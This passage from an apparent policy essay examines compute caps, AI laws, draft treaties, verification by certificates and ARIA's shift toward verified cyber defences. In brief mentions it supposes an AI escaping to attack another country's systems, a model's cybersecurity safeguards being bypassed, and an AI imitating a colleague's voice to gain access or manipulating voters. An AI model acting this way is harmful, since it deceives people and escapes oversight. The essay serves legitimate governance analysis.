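If companies may keep advancing under a licence and open-weight developers stay only months behind, any new dangerous capability will be publicly available within months. A cap therefore has to apply before anyone trains the dangerous model. Deleting the model afterwards would not be enough, because training normally leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to another state that they are all gone. FlexHEGs could help by encrypting a model so that it runs only on approved devices, but this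 requires that its developer trained it on such devices and did not publish it.

Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it work longer on each problem, which a training cap does not limit. This weakness may matter less if the model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of extra computing, because its user will then need a large cluster that inspectors may already be watching.

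*Distributed training* is harder to control because it splits one training run between distant sites, so no single cluster looks large. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but companies keep publishing better methods. Regulators could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or monitor smaller clusters, which is more intrusive.

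Some chips will be missing from any register. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that large-scale smuggling undermines American export controls. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and these are only charges, but a case of that size would involve enough hardware to matter.

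Legal sales spread chips too, and Barnett reports that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. If the computing power outside anyone's control grew 2.5-fold a year, for example, and r were 3, what people could do with it would grow more than sevenfold a year. Barnett recommends selling chips mainly to large cloud companies, which could rent them to everyone else, because tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already scattered.

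Omohundro, who had proposed making every powerful chip require a proof, conceded in 2025 that hardware control might not be enough. He wrote that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres that governments could regulate. But recent results with small models that reason well about mathematics suggested that even tiny models on mobile phones might cause harm. Nobody is likely to put guarantee processors in all the world's phones, and Sastry and colleagues recommend that compute governance exclude small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy.

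The usual reply is that frontier models still need large clusters. New capabilities tend to appear first in the biggest models and reach small ones later, so governments that control the clusters can delay the first dangerous model. Petrie and colleagues concede that flexHEGs will probably be able to govern only the most compute-intensive frontier of AI.

The reply is right about the next few years, but it assumes that a system is dangerous only if it is more capable than everyone else's. A system that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after more capable systems exist, and the number of chips needed to build one keeps falling. A lone hacker may eventually be able to build a dangerous system, as Yudkowsky warned, but about thirty years later than he expected.

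## Do laws or agreements between states now hold unverified systems back?

As of December 2026, no law or treaty stops a developer from building or releasing a general AI system merely because nobody can guarantee its safety. The guaranteed-safe plan needs a rule that does this for every general system above some level of capability. The rule would have to cover training as well as release, since a developer could use an unreleased dangerous model privately or have it stolen. It would also have to apply in every country able to build such a system, which now includes at least the United States and China.

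### Certified uses and disclosed models

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general law on AI, but it treats uses and models very differently. If a company sells AI as a safety component for managing the electricity supply, the Act classes the product as high-risk. Before selling it, the company has to set up a risk-management system, document the product, provide for human oversight and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The maker of a certified grid controller could present its proof at this stage, but the Act does not require one, and for electricity the company carries out the assessment itself.

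These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for uses in listed areas such as electricity, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

A general-purpose model has no single use to assess, so the Act puts duties on its developer. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer then must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and demand that it restrict or withdraw a model.

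The Commission can therefore stop a model, but only after finding the danger. Under the guaranteed-safe plan, the developer would have to show that the danger was acceptably small. The Act also exempts military and national-security uses. Its duties apply to models on the European market, so it does little about a model that an American or Chinese developer uses only internally.

Even the scope of the duty to report incidents is unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because nobody is sure which incidents the duty covers. Regulators who do not hear about such incidents will find it hard to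 judge when to use their power to withdraw a model.

California's frontier law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. But they write the framework themselves, so a company could comply by setting a low standard and meeting it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law's effect depends largely on how strictly the state applies it, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

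New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours.

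A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) has since called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders can verify. The signatories did not intend the framework to replace government action, but they expected AI to advance too fast for them to wait for governments to act.

American federal policy on AI is mostly voluntary. In September 2026, Congress had still not reached a consensus and President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and executives from leading technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a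 board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text acknowledges that Congress might one day turn these steps into law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

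A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would make some duties compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, taking it from a longer draft that they had negotiated for months. Obernolte had struggled to find a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws. According to LawAI, Trahan said the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the draft.

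The FRONTIER Act would require disclosures about frontier models but would not write technical safety standards into the statute. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this one of the bill's main strengths because criteria that suit today's models will soon be out of date. That is a good reason to keep a particular test out of the statute, but a weaker reason to have no binding standard at all, since Congress could tell an agency to set one and keep it current, as it does for aircraft and drugs.

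China comes closer to requiring permission in advance. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the assessment is largely about what content the AI may generate, and the rule does not cover models that companies develop but don't offer to the public.

These laws suit the domain-by-domain part of the plan much better than they suit restraint. Regulators are used to approving products for particular uses, and a proof would fit into that process. The maker of a small controller for one grid will eventually have to assess it before selling it, while the developer of a general system that could write or attack such controllers mostly has to describe and manage the risks. It would also be hard to merge these laws into a single international rule. CSIS's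 *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with laws and voluntary schemes elsewhere, found broad agreement on the outline of frontier regulation but disagreement on key definitions and scope, two issues that have often held up legislation.

### Testing, delay or prohibition

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed the most detailed recent plan for American law. In June 2026, he argued that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how quickly AI can build better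 AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole.

Amodei's plan would require testing and delay but not proof, and the government could forbid a particular training run if it looked too risky. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this delay to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). These waits are short compared with what the guaranteed-safe roadmaps need, since about forty 90-day delays would add up to ten years.

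Amodei's plan was not meant to delay general AI by ten years, because he thinks that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also believes that developers can make general AI safe by careful training and testing, in which case the world does not need to wait for certificates. But if he is wrong, his plan would let developers build the systems that the guaranteed-safe roadmaps are meant to prevent, after a few months of checks. The embedded evaluators would still help a stricter regime by making it harder for a company to hide how far ahead its internal models are.

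Amodei was also among the AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*) and more than 1,200 by the next day.

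The signatories wanted governments to be able to impose a delay later, but did not call for proof, testing, delay or prohibition now. OpenAI supported the effort in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and expected that "at some point" the world might need to pace AI's advance. The letter's aim matters to the guaranteed-safe plan because monitoring takes years to build, and a government that decided tomorrow to restrain AI would have few means of doing so. But whoever controls the tools also has to decide when to use them, and the signatories could agree on the letter without agreeing on that.

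Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), that the bill would apply to systems people already use. That is a serious political problem for the bill, but a law that applied only to systems more capable than any in existence would not address today's dangers.

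Of the three proposals, only the Sanders and Casar bill would restrain general AI for as long as the guaranteed-safe plan requires, and it would apply only in the United States. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh notes, but Trump could veto any such bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

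Opponents make several arguments. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that it can afford and its smaller competitors cannot. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, and a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies, as California did with its framework duty. The charge does not apply to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop the leading companies from doing the work they are best at. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

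Trump's objection is about China. In early November he said that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). If China would carry on regardless, a strict American law would weaken the United States without preventing a dangerous system from appearing. This is a strong argument against acting alone for long, and also an argument for seeking an agreement with China, unless one believes that no agreement could work.

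### Two draft treaties

MIRI once hoped to build a Friendly AI that would restrain everyone, but now wants governments to do so by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the training of more powerful general models until the world knew how to proceed safely.

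The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposes a more permissive treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). This conditional AI safety treaty would let developers keep training powerful models unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. The drafts differ mainly in what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe.

| | MIRI's draft | Conditional AI safety treaty |
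|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10²² FLOP, or a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Training above a compute threshold |
| Limit | Monitoring up to 10²⁴ FLOP and a ban above it, plus a ban on some AI research | No fixed ban, but a pause if the risks are unacceptable |
| Inspection | Larger clusters only at declared sites, with chip tracking and checks on use | Audits of models, security against theft, and company governance |
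| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or force against AI facilities as a last resort | A network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development |

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft is at least a hundred times below the largest training runs companies have already done, so it would stop frontier training at once. Scholefield and colleagues list other proposed thresholds for international oversight, which range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, all below California's 10²⁶.

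The limit on clusters helps to enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which seems safe only while training methods stay much the same. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in four years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce what now takes about 8 × 10²⁵, close to the frontier of recent years. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Such a ban would be very intrusive, and inspectors would find it much harder to police than a limit on chips, because a researcher can test an idea on a few machines and describe it in an email.

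The conditional treaty needs no ban on research, but its auditors would have the harder task of judging whether a frontier model is too dangerous to continue with, which nobody can yet do reliably. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change a model's score, and testers cannot anticipate every way the model might do harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI safety institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function".

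The burden of proof then matters a great deal. Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, wants tests so convincing that a bad result would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Most models will go ahead if regulators have to prove danger. No general model can now meet the guaranteed-safe programme's standard of proof, because nobody knows how to write the specification. A conditional treaty that required developers to meet that standard would in practice be close to MIRI's ban until the science improved.

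Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think their draft would be technically good enough to hold off superintelligence if states adopted it now, but they say the political will does not yet exist. The draft's last resort, attacking a data centre, is frightening because it could start a war with a nuclear power. Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggested a milder form of pressure. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards, and member states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. This might work well on a country that depends on exports, but the United States and China, the countries that matter most, are large enough to resist it.

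### Finding the system that nobody declared

To check compliance with either treaty, states could first register advanced chips using factory records. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and find out what they were being used for, perhaps with help from devices that some researchers want to attach to the chips. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites using satellite images, electricity use and shipments of cooling equipment. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make it safer for staff to report secret projects.

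No single method has to be very good. For a fifteen-year wait in ARIA's game, inspectors needed only about a 44 per cent chance of finding a secret project in time, if a severe penalty followed. If each of k independent methods has a chance q of finding the project, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If four detection methods were independent and each had a 15 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, at least one would find it 48 per cent of the time. They are not really independent, because a government that builds underground, with its own power station and a small, loyal staff, defeats several of them at once.

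Dalrymple and colleagues, and later Ammann, argue that certificates would let rivals verify each other's systems without trusting each other. The country receiving a proof can run its own checker, which rejects a bad proof no matter who sent it. The sender might still worry that the certificate would reveal how its system works. A *zero-knowledge proof* could avoid this by using cryptography to convince the recipient that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

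Suppose that Britain wants to show a rival that its grid controller is certified. It could do so in four steps:

1. The two countries agree on a world model m and a specification ψ, and on a program for checking certificates.
2. Britain publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its controller π. The fingerprint commits Britain to that exact controller but does not reveal how it works.
3. Britain produces a zero-knowledge proof that it has a controller with this fingerprint, and a certificate for it that the agreed program accepts.
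4. The rival checks the proof. It learns that the controller meets ψ if the grid behaves as m describes, and nothing more.

This is plausible for a small controller. Cryptographers would only have to prove that a fairly short program accepted a file, which should take much less computing than proving facts about an entire training run. But the rival still has to know the model m, and an accurate model of a national grid would help anyone planning to attack it. If Britain hid the model too, the rival could not tell whether it was realistic. Someone also has to confirm that the controller running the grid is the one with the published fingerprint.

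None of this covers systems without certificates. The rival still needs chip registers, inspectors and spies to find those, even with better proofs.

Once states have a ban they can enforce by other means, certificates would give them a fair way to grant exemptions. Each government could check for itself that a system deserved its exemption, so none would have to rely on an inspectorate it suspected of favouring the others.

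### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Supporters of an AI treaty often point to nuclear weapons. Efforts to limit their spread have worked better than Yudkowsky's challenge to try banning nuclear weapons worldwide first might suggest. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves part of the credit, along with alliances, export controls and threats.

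Rivals have also accepted inspectors at sensitive sites. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors spent thirteen years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, checking what came out, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Chip factories are few and large, and inspectors could watch them in much the same way.

Nuclear material is easier to monitor than AI in two respects. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon typically needs about 90 per cent, so a measurement can show that a country has gone beyond civilian use. By contrast, the same AI chips can train a permitted model for drug research one month and a forbidden general model the next. A stolen model can also be copied many times, which is impossible with uranium.

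Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites, but they uncovered its secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites. An AI agreement that relied on certificates and declared data centres would repeat the mistake of inspecting only what governments declare.

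The most important difference from nuclear arms control is that the guaranteed-safe plan requires the leading countries to restrain themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, and those five then had good reason to stop others from getting them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which is a success by nuclear standards, but nine with unverified general AI might be far too many, because even a small yearly risk from each adds up over a long wait.

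The Non-Proliferation Treaty also entered into force only 25 years after the first bomb. Nuclear arms control therefore gives some reason to think rivals can verify an agreement, but very little reason to expect one soon.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. According to a White House fact sheet, the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's account (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*,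 2026).

A hotline is worth having because a quick explanation might prevent a war if an AI escaped in one country and attacked systems in the other. But it helps only after something has gone wrong, and neither government promised to build anything more slowly.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the US and China to use their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest start on the common standards any treaty needs.

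After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

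Even a detailed written version of the agreement would cover only how armed forces use AI, so either country could comply fully and still train the most powerful uncertified system in the world.

The American government's other statements and actions that autumn point towards competition. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", which would presumably include an international inspectorate with the power to enter American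 data centres.

In a stag hunt, each side has to be fairly sure that the other will hold back, and these contacts give neither much reason to think so. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, the issues left over from Shenzhen for that meeting include tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.

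## Can verified defences make restraint less necessary?

ARIA has reorganised its programme around the hope that verified defences can make restraint less necessary. If the software that runs power grids, hospitals and AI laboratories has no exploitable flaws, an uncertified AI can do less damage, and it matters less that no law or treaty restrains it. ARIA set out in 2024 to demonstrate a safe way of deploying powerful AI, but by May 2026 it was mainly trying to help society withstand powerful AI that others deploy without guarantees. This change is the clearest test so far of what the guaranteed-safe approach can offer without the restraint it depends on.

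### How ARIA changed course

The original programme planned to build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. It would also give a non-profit £18 million to develop machine learning that used those tools, and pay other teams to apply the results to tasks such as grid balancing. Nine research teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

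ARIA cut the machine-learning work first. Its archive of funding calls shows that it had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities this work was meant to develop would soon appear in ordinary frontier models, and that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer raised the idea of stopping immediately.

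ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of its "cyber-physical" projects, in which software controls physical equipment, according to a notice on its programme page. The notice is undated, but it refers to the November decision as "late last year", so ARIA wrote it in 2026. A document from May of that year treats the cancellation as settled. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions, but the certified grid controller, the programme's standard example, lost its planned next stage.

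ARIA meant the applications to demonstrate a way of offering AI to customers that was much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. A safer product offers little protection if the dangerous one is also available. ARIA had assumed that developers might keep high-risk, dual-use AI (AI that can do both useful and harmful work) from becoming "openly available", but wrote that faster progress had since proved this wrong. The notice does not define "openly available", but the comparison with chatbots suggests that it means offered to the public, whether or not people can download the model.

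In May 2026, ARIA published its second thesis, by Ammann, who had taken over as programme director when Dalrymple became technical adviser. The first thesis expressed hope for a worldwide consensus that would make cooperation each player's best choice. In the second, Ammann writes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and that ARIA will therefore work on *societal resilience*, society's ability to withstand attacks or accidents involving AI. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools. In May ARIA also offered £20 million for three to six teams to build verified cybersecurity software and for one team to attack it. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

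This is limited evidence against restraint. The second thesis cites measurements of AI progress to support its claim about speed, but it gives no evidence for its claim about consensus. "Less likely" does not mean impossible, and what is timely for a programme with eighteen months left may not be timely for a government. Dalrymple also had a practical reason for the change, since projects in information technology produce results sooner. A diplomat could accept every fact in ARIA's account and still reasonably work for a treaty. However, ARIA had designed the original plan and set money aside for it, so its loss of confidence is stronger evidence than an outside critic's doubts would be.

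There was some restraint in the following months. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June because someone had found a way round its cybersecurity safeguards, and lifted the restrictions by 30 June. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it had paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests found significant progress in the model's coding and cybersecurity abilities. So governments and companies can hold back a general model when they see a specific danger. But the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted about three weeks, while the original plan allowed for a wait of up to fifteen years.

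### Why proof might favour the defender

AI has become very good at finding flaws in software. According to ARIA's call for proposals of 20 May 2026, one Anthropic model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and another found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first. Ammann supports this in the letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), but calls it a cat-and-mouse game. A better bug-finder helps both sides about equally. But an attacker can use a flaw immediately, while a defender has to write a fix, wait until the system can safely go offline, and install it. Each fix removes one flaw, and nobody knows how many are left.

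A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. ARIA's argument for this covers what it calls *pure cyber*, meaning attacks that consist only of sending bits to a machine. The attacker looks for an input that puts a program into a state its designers did not intend. Suppose that δ(s, x) is the state the program enters when it is in state s and receives input x. Engineers then look for a set of states I with three properties:

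- the program starts in I;
- I contains no unsafe state;
- if s is in I, then δ(s, x) is in I for *every* input x.

If they can prove all three, no sequence of inputs will lead to an unsafe state. The reasoning is the same as for the barrier certificate that kept the microgrid's voltage within limits. Because the last condition covers every possible input, the result holds whether an unskilled person or a superintelligent AI chooses the inputs.

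This gives certificates a use they did not have in the original plan. Certifying a grid controller does not limit a rival's AI, but certifying the network gateway in front of the grid limits what any AI can achieve by attacking through it. The gateway's owner can install it without anyone else's agreement. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a local strategy that thousands of organisations can carry out separately, and the early ones benefit even if the rest are slow.

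Resilience can also partly substitute for a shorter wait. In the earlier illustration, ten developers each had a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the world had a 22 per cent chance of getting through fifteen years without one. If better defences stopped half of those catastrophes, the chance would rise to 47 per cent, almost exactly the same as if the wait were half as long. Ammann hopes that protecting critical infrastructure will preserve people's ability to cooperate during this period, which would make a pivotal act against other developers less tempting.

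### What seL4 and HACMS proved

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Its proofs show that an attacker who takes over an unimportant program cannot use it to reach a critical one. In August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that works on these proofs, completed the last of the main security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, which shows that a program cannot learn information it has no permission to see (Proofcraft, 2026).

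The American defence research agency DARPA tested this kind of software in vehicles between 2012 and 2017, under a programme called HACMS. Its teams built verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

HACMS is good evidence that formal proof can protect real machines from skilled people. It is weaker evidence about protecting a whole economy, because the software in a vehicle is small and the teams could rebuild the parts that mattered. The attackers were also human. A cleverer attacker has no advantage against the proof itself, but is more likely to notice something the specification left out. ARIA is therefore paying for an independent team of attackers, who use AI and can watch the builders throughout. The builders have six weeks to write and verify a component,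 the attackers have one week to break it, and the following week is for settling the report and the next target.

### Checking DNA orders

In 2025, Ammann applied similar reasoning to biology, in response to critics who said that judging how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann argued that a useful guarantee requires much less. A virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone, so a program could model how each protein that a DNA sequence codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. If none of these interactions could let the virus in, it could not infect people. The check would err on the side of caution, wrongly flagging some helpful gene therapies.

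DNA synthesisers would refuse to make a flagged sequence unless someone had already found an antibody against it. Clinics would be able to produce those antibodies when needed, and a monitoring network would look for flagged sequences in environmental samples. Ammann said this was too hard for current technology in various ways. Even if it worked, it would need other tests for toxins and crop diseases.

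Like a verified gateway, the synthesiser would apply its check to everyone, including users of an uncertified AI. But the politics are much harder, because a utility can protect itself by installing a verified gateway, while a company that sells checked synthesisers protects nobody if a terrorist can buy an unchecked one elsewhere. Governments would have to impose the check on every manufacturer, and perhaps recall older machines. This kind of defence still depends on a form of restraint, though regulating DNA synthesisers may well be easier than regulating general AI.

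### What attackers could still do

One project that ARIA suggests shows the limits of a software proof. A team would write and verify software that decides which devices may connect to which others through WireGuard, a program for making private connections over the internet. The proof would establish that only authorised devices can reach a given machine, and that this stays true when an administrator adds a device, changes its keys or withdraws its access. But the proof doesn't cover whether each identity went to the right person. If an AI phones an employee, imitates a colleague's voice and obtains a valid identity, the verified software will work as specified and let it in.

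ARIA's definition of "pure cyber" excludes such deception, along with badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. Citing industry reports, ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. So even perfect code everywhere would leave at least 60 per cent of today's losses, and attackers who could no longer break the code would presumably put more effort into deceiving people. ARIA replies that defenders could also concentrate on the remaining weaknesses, which would make a successful attack more expensive overall. That seems right for ordinary crime, which these figures mostly describe, but nobody knows what share of catastrophic attacks would depend on flawed code.

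An attack may also target a level below the one the proof covers. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, can introduce a flaw that was not in the original. A verified compiler, CompCert, exists and took six person-years, but the chip itself is harder to verify. Proving that a chip follows its rules requires those rules to be written in mathematics, and the official description is often hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, with ambiguities that are noticed only when two manufacturers interpret them differently.

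Most existing software has no proof at all. On 1 December 2026, the British government confirmed that AI had found 1,352 security flaws in 548 collections of code from 18 departments. One flaw might have let an outsider run malicious code on a government digital service. According to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026), the government says it has fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had used them. It has not published how many were critical, so the total may look worse than it is. But the trial covered only some of the government's code. The result supports patching, which can help old systems now. The government is spending another £24 million to expand the work, slightly more than ARIA offered for verified software.

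ARIA proposes surrounding old systems with verified components, such as gateways and remote-login software. A utility can then keep its twenty-year-old control software behind a verified gateway. This is probably the quickest way to get some benefit from proofs, but an attacker who logs in with stolen credentials will still reach the old software, which hasn't changed.

Verified infrastructure is even less useful against an AI that does not need to break in, such as one that uses valid messages to persuade people to vote a certain way or distrust their doctors. To prove that an AI will not manipulate anyone, engineers would need a model of human psychology that can be vague but must never be wrong. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI have asked how anyone could write such a model, and Ammann never promised that the approach could provide this proof.

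A firewall also can't prevent economic displacement, because a company that replaces its staff with an uncertified AI gives the AI access on purpose. If many companies and ministries do this, people may lose much of their influence over what those institutions do. The second thesis treats this danger as a problem for social scientists as well as engineers. The question is whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels through which people keep them broadly aligned with human interests.

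Verified defences also leave a gap for new physical technology. Every proof about a computer relies on assumptions about how its hardware behaves, and an AI that discovers a new way to disturb the hardware can make those assumptions false. An AI might also build a weapon that attacks people or buildings directly. A DNA check might block the first step in Yudkowsky's old scenario, in which an AI orders custom DNA to start building molecular machines, but it would not detect a danger its designers never thought of.

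### How fast protection could spread

The seL4 proof covered 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because ARIA notes the effort has tended to grow faster than the size of the system. AI is now making proofs much easier to find, which is the main reason to think the next decade will be different.

Even so, Proofcraft's progress shows how much work remains after the first success. seL4's original proof dates from 2009. For 64-bit Arm processors, the company proved that the code does what its specification requires in 2024, that programs cannot make unauthorised changes in 2025, and that they cannot read unauthorised information in 2026. In June 2026 it finished a years-long proof for a version of seL4 that suits cars and other machines with strict timing. That proof covers only RISC-V processors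 so far, and the company must still adapt it for Arm.

ARIA's own projects will be quick by comparison, but there are few of them. The first were due to begin in September 2026, and all must end by November 2027, which leaves time for seven or eight of the eight-week cycles. Even if ARIA funded six teams of builders, the most it planned for, and each team finished a component every cycle, the total would be under fifty. But a well-chosen component could protect many machines. ARIA gives the example of SSH, the standard software for logging in to servers remotely, in which a single flaw can expose millions of computers.

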